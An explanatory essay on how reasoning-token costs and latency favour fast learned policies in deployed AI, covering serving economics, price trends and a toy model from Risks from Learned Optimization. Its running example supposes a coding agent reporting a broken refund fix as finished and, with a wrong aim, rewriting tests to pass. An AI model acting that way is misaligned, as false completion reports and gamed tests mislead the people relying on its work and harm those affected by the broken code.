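# How serving cost and response time push deployed AI towards fast learned policies

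## What is a fast learned policy, and when is reliance on it excessive?

A fast learned policy is a mapping from situations to responses that a system learns in training and then applies in one quick step, without working out each response afresh. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* defines it as a choice of action at each state. A chess player follows such a policy when they recognise an opening and play the usual reply instead of calculating a move, which is slower.

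Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, can answer at once or first generate a long stretch of reasoning. The reasoning often improves the answer, but it costs money and takes time on every request, so a company that serves a model to millions of people has a constant incentive to use less of it. Widely used AI systems may therefore rely on learned responses in cases where they could do better by reasoning.

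### Tokens, training and inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) arranged in layers. To produce one token, a computer runs the text so far through all the layers once, which is called a forward pass. This gives a probability for every possible next token. The computer uses these probabilities to choose one token, adds it to the end of the text, and starts the next pass.

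The number of layers in a model limits how many sequential steps of computation it can do in one pass. The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results, which later passes can build on. The tokens it generates to work through a problem before its visible answer are called reasoning tokens, and together they are usually called a chain of thought. Many products have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much of this text the model generates.

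Training a model means adjusting its weights over many examples, and the developer pays for that once. Inference means running the trained model to produce an answer, which costs money on every request. Reasoning tokens are generated during inference, so they add to that cost and to the latency, the time a user waits. If extra training can make a model answer well with fewer reasoning tokens, the developer pays for that training once and saves money on each later request.

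A coding agent is a language model that can edit a programmer's files, run programs and read the output. Suppose a user asks one to fix a function that calculates refunds, and none of the project's tests call that function. The agent changes four lines and runs the tests, which are short programs that check whether the code returns the right results. Every test passes. In training, code that passed its tests nearly always worked, so the agent can stop here and report the job as done. Or it can use a few hundred more tokens to check whether any test calls the refund function, and so whether passing the tests is evidence that the fix works.

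### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* borrows names for these two approaches from Bayesian statistics. Direct optimization computes each response when it is needed, by evaluating candidates against an objective. The standard example is tree search in chess, where a program tries out continuations from the current position, scores the resulting positions and picks the most promising move. Amortized optimization uses a data set of situations and good solutions to fit a function that maps situations to solutions. For a new situation, the system only has to evaluate that function. It is called "amortized" because the fitting takes a lot of computation, which is spread over all later uses.

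A commenter on the post was confused by Millidge's formulas and suggested simpler ones. For a situation $x$ and a set $A$ of responses that the system can consider, direct optimization is

$$g(x)=\arg\min_{y\in A} L(y),$$

where the loss $L(y)$ is lower the better the response $y$ serves the objective. Amortized optimization is

$$g(x)=f_{\hat\phi}(x),\qquad \hat\phi=\arg\min_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(y,f_\phi(x))\big],$$

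where $\phi$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the data set, and $L$ now measures how far the network's output lies from the recorded solution. Both formulas contain a minimization, but at different times. In the direct case it happens after $x$ has come in, and again for every new $x$. In the amortized case it happened in training, and only the evaluation of $f$ remains. The coding agent's $D$ holds a great many projects in which passing tests and working code went together. Whether they go together in this project is something that $f$ can only extrapolate, unless the situation $x$ contains a clue and training has made $f$ sensitive to it.

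Direct and amortized optimization can use the same objective. Another commenter gave the example of a reward model, a network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. A developer can have a language model write many answers to each request and keep the one with the highest score. This is direct optimization, and it takes computation on every request. Or the developer can use the scores to train the language model until its first attempt scores well, which is amortized optimization.

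Real systems mix the two. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, plays by tree search, but a neural network proposes which moves to explore. That network is trained to predict how often earlier searches visited each move, so it summarizes many past searches in a form that takes little compute to run. Reasoning language models also mix the two, because a learned function produces every token, but the model can use those tokens to list and compare options. Millidge describes chain of thought as eliciting "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability".

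He also thought that a single forward pass was poorly suited to search, because search seems to need repetition and branching, while a pass has a fixed length. A commenter disagreed, arguing that nobody knows what direct optimization requires of an architecture, and that language models' skill at imitating goal-directed people suggests that something close to search happens inside the pass. The reply was that training on such a scale could also produce rules of thumb that look goal-directed but involve no search.

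Later experiments support a version of the objection. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network with the tree search switched off. They found that it represents future moves internally, and that altering those representations changes the move it picks. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far ahead language models can look without writing out any steps. They gave each model a star-shaped graph with several equally long branches and the end point of one branch. The model had to name the first node on the way there, which it can't do from local cues. A small network trained from scratch managed three steps of look-ahead. GPT-4o reached five after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with its reasoning switched off and a few worked examples in the prompt. Reaching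 a depth here means doing detectably better than chance, which is a generous standard. Models that learned to write the steps out solved graphs of twenty steps, the largest tested.

So a forward pass can contain some search, though not much in this task. Amortized and direct optimization are better thought of as two ends of a scale. *Going in circles is the way forward*, a 2020 paper on vision, likewise says that amortized and iterative inference "define a continuum", with methods in between that take a few steps where a purely amortized method takes one. From here on, deliberation means working out at run time which response serves the goal, whether by written reasoning or by search.

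### Cached dispositions and instrumental value

Something has instrumental value when it is worth having only as a means to a further end. Passing tests have this kind of value. The user wants working code so that customers get the right refund, and wants the tests to pass because that indicates the code works. If no test covers the refund function, passing every test is worth almost nothing to this user.

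A system can calculate such values when it needs them or store them. Psychologists have studied the same choice in animals and people. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a "model-free" way of learning that keeps the average past reward of each action, as if in a look-up table. Acting on the table takes little computation, but when circumstances change, the entries stay the same until the learner has experienced the consequences. "Model-based" planning calculates from knowledge of what leads to what, which takes a lot of computation but adapts quickly.

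A cached disposition is a stored tendency to respond in a certain way, which a system uses without reconsidering whether the response still serves its purpose. The coding agent has one if a run of passing tests simply triggers the report that the job is done. Experimenters usually test for habits in animals by outcome devaluation. They train an animal to press a lever for food, let it eat until it is full, and see whether it keeps pressing. *Motivational control of habits* describes habitual actions as insensitive to such changes in the reward's value.

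The nearest measurement for a language-model agent concerns household chores, not code. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that had learned text-based household games by imitating successful play. The test used 812 pairs of goals from games the model had not seen. Within each pair, the room, history and available actions were identical, but no action advanced both goals. The agent largely responded to the room and ignored the goal. It ranked a correct action first under both goals in only 19.5% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random choice, and more than half of its errors were actions that would have been correct for the other goal.

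Yet the network contained the relevant knowledge. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could predict an action's effects, such as whether an object would end up hot or clean, with over 97% accuracy, even when the wording of the action gave no hint. *Where's the Plan?*, a 2026 study of planning inside language models, distinguishes information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. The household agent's network contained plenty of information about the effects of actions but used little of it.

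Guo and colleagues then trained the model to rank the same actions under several different goals. Success on unseen games rose from 60.4% to 91.8%, and habitual errors fell to 6.4% of decisions, although the agent still did no planning at run time. A fast response is therefore not necessarily a blind habit, because training can make an amortized policy sensitive to the goal.

Even when a network computes an answer, that answer may not decide its action. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network favoured at each successive layer. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which some middle layer had found the winning move but the final output dropped it, usually for a quieter one. The internal look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but a stored preference for safe play, presumably sound in most games, overrode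 it in the late layers of the same forward pass. When the researchers pushed the network's activations against that preference, the network recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

### When reliance is excessive

Relying on a stored response can be reasonable. In most projects the tests cover the code, and an agent that rechecked this after every run would spend money to reach the same answer. Weber and Taneja (2026) measured this kind of waste in *Making Agents More Consistent* by giving agents 42 database questions three times each. In the set-ups where they could meter reasoning separately, over 95% of the generated tokens went into planning, although the plan never changed. Depending on the model, 38% to 74% of the questions got inconsistent answers. A stored script gave identical output in all 456 repeated runs, was statistically no worse than the reasoning it replaced, and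 used 14% to 56% fewer tokens per request.

These preliminary results come from staff of the company that proposes the method, but they also include the method's errors. A check decides which requests go to the script. It wrongly let through 2.6% of ordinary rephrasings and 26% of inputs near the edge of what the script could handle. When it let those edge inputs through, the script made the same mistake every time.

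The problem, then, lies in edge cases. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* lists when slower inference should be worth the extra time and energy in perception: when the situation is novel, the input is ambiguous, accuracy is paramount, or time and energy are plentiful. A refund function that no test covers meets at least two of these conditions, because it is unusual for the agent and mistakes could affect other people's money.

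Excess reliance is a working term for acting on a stored response when the same system, or its teacher, would have acted better after more deliberation. A closely related idea in statistics is the amortization gap, which *Everything Is Prediction* defines as the extra loss from using one shared map instead of doing inference separately for each case. Excess reliance has to be measured against a baseline, and there are two to choose from.

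One baseline is the same model with more thinking. For example, the coding agent could do the refund task at low and then at high reasoning effort. If it reports success at low effort but discovers at high effort that the tests don't cover the function, it was able to find the problem but didn't use that ability at low effort. Both runs use the same weights, so the difference can only come from the deliberation or from chance, which repeated runs can account for.

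For distilled models, the other baseline is the teacher. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher that is larger or reasons longer. The student might learn the teacher's habit of stopping when the tests pass but not its tendency to check what the tests cover. More thinking might then not help the student at all, and only a comparison with the teacher would reveal the loss. This baseline is harder to interpret because a smaller model is often just weaker, so a gap between student and teacher can reflect missing ability rather than reliance on a shortcut.

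A gap between the same model's scores with and without written steps is not enough to show excessive reliance. In Xu and colleagues' tests on graphs, a model does far better when it writes out its steps. The researchers attribute this mainly to training, because a model that gets feedback only on its final answers rarely discovers a strategy for working through many steps without writing them out. They cite earlier work in which small networks that practised on shallow and deep problems together managed at least 15 steps in a single pass. A model that never found such a strategy lacks an ability, so its low score is not evidence of a stored response. Checking whether any test mentions a function takes only a step or two, so a failure there points much more clearly to a stored response. More deliberation can also make results worse. Weber and Taneja cite work by Cuadron and colleagues on a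 benchmark of real software repairs, in which picking the solution with the least overthinking raised accuracy and cut the cost. The definition of excessive reliance compares what a system does with what it could do and leaves out price, so a developer may have excellent reasons to accept some excess reliance to keep a product cheap and quick.

### A wrong answer and a wrong aim

There are at least two possible explanations when the coding agent reports a broken refund function as finished. The agent may be aiming for working code and have given a wrong answer because it misjudged the evidence. Or it may be aiming to pass the tests, in which case its aim is wrong, but it made no mistake in pursuing it. The agent's behavior on this task is the same either way, but it would probably differ if a test failed and the easiest way to make it pass was to rewrite the test. An agent with the wrong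 aim will tend to rewrite the test, while one that merely misjudged the test coverage has no reason to.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) make a related distinction between an ability, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, and a disposition, what it does when its abilities are intact. A drop in a test score can come from either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about goals, warning that consistent failure may reflect limited capability and be no evidence of what the agent was pursuing. A cached disposition is also not yet an aim. The household agent that picked the right action for the wrong goal was not pursuing that other goal in any useful sense, since it would have done the same thing with either goal.

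Watching the agent succeed or fail isn't enough to tell these apart. One could also tell the coding agent that the tests don't cover refunds. If it then writes a proper check, its aim was fine and it had only failed to look. If it can explain why the passing tests prove nothing here but still stops as soon as they pass, the fault lies in its dispositions. If it can't follow the point, it lacks an ability, and the episode is little evidence of what it was aiming for.

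## What does it cost to let a model think before it answers?

The coding agent would use a few hundred tokens to check whether any test covers the refund function. That would take a few seconds and cost about half a cent at the list price of a leading model in autumn 2026. Few programmers would notice that, but reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens, and both the cost and the wait grow with its length.

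### How a provider serves an answer

A request starts with the prompt, which contains the user's question and any instructions, files and earlier conversation. All of this text exists before the model starts, so the chip can process thousands of prompt tokens in parallel in one forward pass. It stores intermediate results for each token in memory, in the key-value cache, which later passes reuse instead of computing them again.

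A model needs one pass to generate each token of its answer, and in each pass the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives formulas for the simplest case, in which the whole model fits on one chip and the texts are short. Let $N$ be the number of parameters (another word for weights), $p$ the bytes that each parameter takes up, $B$ the bytes the chip can read per second, $C$ the arithmetic operations it can do per second, and $b$ the number of requests it works on at once. Then

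$$\text{time per token}=\max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right),\qquad \text{chip time per token}=\max\left(\frac{pN}{bB},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right).$$

Reading the weights takes $pN/B$. The arithmetic takes $2Nb/C$, since each parameter needs about one multiplication and one addition for every request. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the total time is the longer of the two. Dividing that by $b$ gives the chip time for each user's token.

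Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each. An Nvidia H100, the chip in Erdil's examples, takes about 5 milliseconds to read them from memory and about 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one request, so with a single user it spends almost all its time reading memory.

Providers therefore put many requests into one batch. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for every request. Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long at a batch size of $b^*=pC/2B$, roughly 300 requests on an H100. Up to that size, an extra user costs almost nothing. At the rent of $2 an hour that Erdil assumes, a million tokens would cost $2.65 with one user and about one cent with 300.

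Actual costs are well above one cent because the formula leaves out long texts, communication between chips and idle hours. Fireworks, a company that serves open models, charged 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B in 2024. But serving more requests at once does lower the cost, as the formula predicts. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites measurements by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 when the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

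Batching also explains why output costs more than input. A 2,000-token prompt is a batch in itself, because the chip reads the weights once for all its tokens. An output token can share that read only with other users' tokens. If batches were always full, input and output would cost the same under the formula, since both need $2N$ operations per token. But it is hard to keep batches full. Each request also has its own key-value cache, which the chip must read again for every new token and can't share between users. Long reasoning makes this cache grow, leaving less memory for other users' requests.

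List prices reflect this difference. In July 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the launch prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The largest model, Sol, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The middle model, Terra, cost $2.50 and $15, and the smallest, Luna, cost $1 and $6. Cached input cost 90% less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 for input and $20 for output that autumn, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. Providers charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate.

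### Faster output means fewer users per chip

A provider can speed up the output by splitting the model over several chips, so that each has fewer weights to read. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and this takes longer with more chips, so past a certain number, adding chips makes the output slower. In a simple version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B reaches its maximum speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 chips.

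The chips also exchange more data as the batch grows. To serve text quickly, a provider often has to use a smaller batch than would be cheapest, so fewer users share the chips and each costs more to serve. The size of the increase depends on the network between the chips. With unlimited bandwidth, top speed would cost only about three times the minimum per token. Erdil calls this figure unrealistic because the gap between the two costs is much wider on real networks.

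A smaller model is faster as well as cheaper. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If an 8-billion-parameter model produces 400 tokens a second, the rule predicts 135 for 70 billion parameters and 56 for 405 billion, which agrees with the best speeds that leading providers reached on Nvidia chips. A developer can therefore halve the wait by halving the number of tokens or by using a model a quarter of the size.

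### One answer, with and without reasoning

Suppose a user asks a question whose answer takes 300 tokens. The model either answers at once or first generates 6,000 reasoning tokens. Output costs $20 per million tokens, as with Opus 5.5, and the model generates an assumed 75 tokens a second.

| | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 300 | 6,300 |
| Cost | 0.6 cents | 12.6 cents |
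| Time | 4 seconds | 84 seconds |

The reasoning makes the output 21 times as expensive and the wait 21 times as long. The user sees none of the answer for the first 80 seconds. An agent that reasoned at this length before each of twenty actions would add $2.40 and about 27 minutes to the job.

Including the cost of input makes the ratio smaller. With a 2,000-token prompt at $4 per million tokens, the totals are 1.4 and 13.4 cents, a ratio of just under ten. A coding agent that reads many files before writing a short reply may spend more on input than on reasoning.

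The choice of model matters at least as much. In late July 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's price to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. At that rate, the full 6,300 tokens cost about 0.76 cents, only slightly more than the answer alone costs on Opus 5.5. At the same time, OpenAI introduced a mode that makes Sol run 2.5 times as fast, according to the newsletter Latent Space. That would cut the 84 seconds in the example to 34, still a long wait for a short answer.

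These are the prices customers pay, and the provider's own costs may be quite different. For the two Llama models, which any company can serve, Erdil found that providers charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for Luna. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, but the engineering work it described alongside the cut had lowered serving costs by 20%, so most of the cut must have come from other savings or a smaller margin. For a company that runs its own chips, the cost of reasoning also depends on demand. When demand is low, 6,000 more tokens cost little more than the electricity, but when it is high, they take up capacity that could have served other users.

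An extra 12 cents is trivial for one valuable question, but for a service with 100 million requests a day it would add up to $12 million a day at list prices. Sums like this influence how long companies let a model think by default, and saving that much can pay for a lot of extra training.

### Paying in training instead

A common approximation for the computation a model takes over its lifetime, counted in arithmetic operations, is

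$$F\approx 6\,N\,D_{\text{training}}+2\,N\,D_{\text{inference}},$$

where $D_{\text{training}}$ is the number of tokens the developer trains the model on and $D_{\text{inference}}$ the number it processes in use. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter and token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about four more. Inference therefore overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training.

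The Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022, estimate the model size and amount of text that give the best quality for a fixed training budget. The estimated optimum is roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, but this excludes the cost of running the model after training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added that cost in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and concluded that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla laws imply. They also trained 47 models to check their formula and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

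A smaller model makes up for extra training computation sooner when its answers are longer. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is exactly as good as one with 35 billion parameters, trained on 5.6 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes twice as much computation to train but half as much for each token in use, so its total computation is lower after 8.4 trillion tokens of use. Ignoring prompts, that is 28 billion answers of 300 tokens each. If the model reasons at length and each answer has 6,300 tokens, it is 1.3 billion answers, about one twenty-first as many.

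The smaller model should pay off even earlier when measured in money, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so each useful operation costs more than in training.

But a smaller model may need more tokens to do the same job, and the 35-billion model would save nothing if it had to reason for twice as long. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) reports that Terra cost half as much per token as Sol at launch. Yet for every reasoning setting of Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna performed better for the same money or equally well for less. So developers have reason to shorten a model's reasoning as well as shrink the model.

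### Does the cost of reasoning last?

Sardana and colleagues wrote before reasoning models became common. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that training can take over so much of the cost in reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains his argument in detail and includes a reply.

Developers make reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. In Ord's view, this training helps mainly by teaching the model to use longer outputs productively. If so, each gain also increases the cost of every request.

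Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to get better results. His evidence is two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation at inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second increase is roughly half the first, so a developer would need about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

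Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that the costs can be high at first, but argues that they don't stay high. Developers can distil large models into small ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and serve them with better software on cheaper chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low reasoning setting. Because each token cost more, the total cost fell by a smaller factor of about three, which at that rate would be a factor of five over a full year.

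Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the upper end, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch AI points out that the charts behind Ord's figure of 10,000 have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that better training methods can change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. These are good reasons not to rely on the figure, but Ord's broader claim, that reasoning models improve largely by using more tokens, doesn't depend on it. Epoch AI mostly agrees with that claim.

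The two sides are largely measuring different things. Ord looks at the cost of the best system at any given time on the hardest tasks it can do, while Epoch AI looks at how the cost of a fixed task falls as cheaper systems appear. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found both trends in one data set in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Each year, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10, while the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

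Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is less pessimistic about the rising bills because models are also doing longer tasks. On the longest tasks that models complete half the time, they cost about 3% of what a human would, and that share hasn't risen. This comparison matters to an employer deciding whether to automate a job, but less to a chat service, where most requests don't replace an hour of anyone's paid work.

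Epoch AI expects costs to fall partly through distillation and more concise reasoning, which are both responses to the cost of reasoning. If a later model does the same task more cheaply because it deliberates less, the saving is partly a result of the pressure on deployed systems towards fast policies. This is another reason not to treat falling costs as evidence against that pressure.

### Price per token and price per task

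Token price alone is a poor measure of what it costs to let a model think, because it leaves out how many tokens a task needs. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But today's models are much more capable, and the mix of models on sale has changed too.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to compare like with like, using list prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The method estimates the equation

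$$\log p_{et}=\alpha+\beta\,\theta_e+\delta_t+\varepsilon_{et},$$

where $p_{et}$ is the price of model listing $e$ in month $t$ and $\theta_e$ is the model's capability, which Zhu estimates from benchmark scores. The term $\delta_t$ then tracks how the price changes from month to month when capability stays the same.

Zhu's main estimate is that this price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other reasonable treatments of the benchmark data give estimates from 29% to 59% a year. Prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

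Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to earlier months. The estimated price per task rose or fell depending on the method, and every interval for the change included zero. Zhu withdrew the per-task finding reported in an earlier version.

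Epoch AI estimated in *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026) that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and accounts for both the number of tokens each model uses and their price. For each score, Epoch AI took the cheapest model that could reach it at the time. OpenAI's o3 answered about 81% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, at $0.30 per question. GPT-5.6 Luna later reached about the same score for $0.0004 per question, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

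Zhu's figures can't confirm or refute this, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest. Zhu also averages over the whole market, whereas Epoch AI follows an ideal customer who always switches to the cheapest model. Real customers don't always do that, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* points out in its account of the report, but they do switch somewhat. Fortune (2026) reported data from the spending platform Ramp showing that the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from 53% to 45% within about a month, so some of the fall in price probably came from switching to cheaper models.

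The thirteenfold figure probably overstates the savings on ordinary work. Developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and Epoch AI found that costs fell more slowly on tests that randomise their content to make this harder. Its February article also warned that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. The cost of achieving a given score also falls more slowly over time, from an average of about 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches that score to 32% a quarter two years later. Even at the slower rate, the cost falls by nearly 80% a year.

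So the price of a fixed amount of thinking is falling, probably fast, which should make more thinking worthwhile. If the price per token in the worked example fell to a tenth, the reasoning would add 1.2 cents instead of 12. A user who values the better answer at five cents would then want it. But the output would still cost 21 times as much as it would without reasoning, so a company with a fixed budget could still serve many more users by leaving the reasoning out. The user would also still wait 84 seconds, because a lower price per token doesn't speed up the response.

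## Why would a price on thinking favour stored shortcuts, and when do these act like goals?

A developer can have the work of finding good answers done in training or at run time. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a small mathematical model to describe how this work might be divided. The paper's main subject is when training produces a network that itself searches for good actions, and what that search would aim at. With one added term, the model also shows how a price on thinking moves work from run time into training.

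### How training divides the work

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so ten bits narrow 1,024 possible policies to one. They suppose that reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits by tuning the network's stored responses, or the network can supply them by searching when a situation comes up.

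Suppose a system meets $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply $P$ bits in total. Let $x$ be the bits of search that the network does at run time and $f(x)$ the bits that training has to spend on teaching it to search that well. The other $P-f(x)$ bits go into stored responses. Training has to spread these over all $N$ kinds of situation, so each kind gets only $(P-f(x))/N$. Search at run time needs no spreading, because all of it goes into the situation at hand. Training then selects

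$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,\qquad f(x)\le P.$$

If the best value $x^*$ lies inside the allowed range, it satisfies $f'(x^*)=N$. Using one more bit for stored responses adds only $1/N$ of a bit to each of the $N$ kinds of situation, so the benefit of teaching search instead grows with $N$.

For example, let $P=100$, $N=10$ and $f(x)=x^2$, so that each further bit of search is harder to teach than the last. The best $x$ is 5. Teaching that much search takes 25 bits and leaves 75 for stored responses, or 7.5 for each kind of situation. With the 5 bits of search added, every situation gets 12.5 bits, compared with 10 without any search.

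Varied tasks favour search for other reasons too. Search can find an action for a situation that never came up in training, while a stored response changes only when training changes it. Search can also be more compact, since listing every turn through a long maze takes far more bits than describing a method for solving any maze. A training process biased towards simple solutions might therefore find the general method even when trained on only one maze. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a few rules give perfect play, so search cannot improve on them.

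### Adding a price

Hubinger and colleagues argue informally that a penalty on running time would lead training to compute useful heuristics in advance and leave less of the optimization to the network. They also offer a conjecture they call speculative about Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates, which roughly corresponds to the time it needs. The conjecture is that neither the shallowest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest gates ever contains a search of its own.

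The formula above has no such penalty, but it is easy to add one as an illustration. Let $\lambda$ be the price of one bit of search, measured in bits of performance. At $\lambda=0.6$, a developer would rather give up half a bit of performance than pay for another bit of search. Training now selects

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x-\lambda x,$$

so that $f'(x^*)=N(1-\lambda)$, and with $f(x)=x^2$ the best $x$ is $N(1-\lambda)/2$.

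| Kinds of situation | Price of search | Bits of search | Stored bits per situation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 4 | 4.2 | 8.2 |

With ten kinds of situation, the price on thinking cuts search from 5 bits to 2, but extra tuning of stored responses makes up for most of the drop, leaving a net loss of 0.9 bits. With twenty kinds, search under the same price rises back to 4 bits, but the net loss doubles to 1.8 bits because stored responses are a poor substitute when training has to cover so many cases.

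A developer who plans to limit thinking in the product has a reason to apply the price during training too. Suppose the developer trains the model for ten kinds of situation without any price and then limits it to 2 bits of search in the product. Its stored responses have only 7.5 bits each, so it reaches 9.5 bits in total, compared with 11.6 for the model trained under the price.

The model with the limit could reach 12.5 bits if someone lifted the limit, so comparing its results at low and high effort would reveal that it relies too much on stored responses. The model trained under the price never learned to search beyond 2 bits, so giving it more time would change nothing. Its loss would show only in a comparison with a model that did learn to search further.

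### How far the model holds

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The choice of $f$ affects the size of the effect but not its direction. The price term only penalises larger values of $x$, so raising $\lambda$ can never increase the best amount of search. If every bit of search were equally hard to teach, say $f(x)=5x$, then with ten kinds of situation training would teach as much search as it could at any price below 0.5 and none at all above it, so a small change in price could determine whether the system plans.

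The assumption that each kind of situation needs a completely different policy is too strong for language models, because practice on one kind of request often helps with another. The effective $N$ may therefore be much smaller than the variety of requests suggests, which makes storing responses more attractive. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is vague, because one can divide the same environment finely or coarsely. They also assume that search is equally hard to teach however many kinds of situation there are, reasoning that a search algorithm looks much the same everywhere.

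The formula adds stored bits and searched bits as if either could replace the other. That is doubtful for tasks with many dependent steps, such as the star-shaped graphs on which models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that helps only once most of it is in place.

A network that must finish its computation in a fixed number of steps is under an implicit time penalty. Hubinger and colleagues expected that letting it save intermediate results would relax this penalty and favour search. They gave the example of a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Reasoning tokens do much the same for a language model, so charging for them restores part of the penalty.

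### When a shortcut goes stale

In the formula, a stored response is as good in use as it was in training. Outside it, the response usually depends on a link between a means and an end, and that link can break. The coding agent from the first section stops when the tests pass because passing tests nearly always meant working code. Let $p$ be the chance that the link has broken in a given case, $L$ the loss if the agent acts on it anyway, and $c$ the cost of checking. If a check always finds a broken link and prevents the loss, it pays on average only when

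$$pL>c.$$

Suppose the link fails once in 1,000 cases, and a check takes 1,000 tokens, which cost 2 cents at $20 per million. If a failure costs the developer $5 in refunds and lost business, the expected loss is half a cent, so the developer skips the check. But the shop whose refund function is broken also loses money, and so do its customers. If the total loss is $50, the expected loss is 5 cents and the agent should check. The developer will only take the others' losses into account if a contract, a court or the shop's choice of supplier passes them back to the developer.

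If tokens were a quarter of the price, the check would cost half a cent and the developer would break even. But the 2 cents don't include the user's time. At 75 tokens a second, the check takes 13 seconds, which adds about 22 cents if a programmer who costs $60 an hour waits for it. Then the check isn't worth making even if the possible loss is $50. Latency may therefore rule out more checks than the price of tokens does, at least when the user waits for the agent instead of leaving it to work in the background.

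The agent can check only the requests most likely to involve a broken link. Suppose an easily spotted cue, such as a function name that appears in no test file, flags one request in 50, and these requests include nine out of ten broken links. The chance of a broken link is then 4.5% in the flagged cases, and a check there prevents an expected loss of more than 22 cents, even counting only the developer's own share. In the remaining cases the chance is about one in 10,000, so a check would cost more than it saved even if the whole $50 counted. Checking only the flagged requests costs an average of 0.04 cents across all requests. A model can therefore judge well when to think even if thinking has a price, provided that training has taught it to notice the cue.

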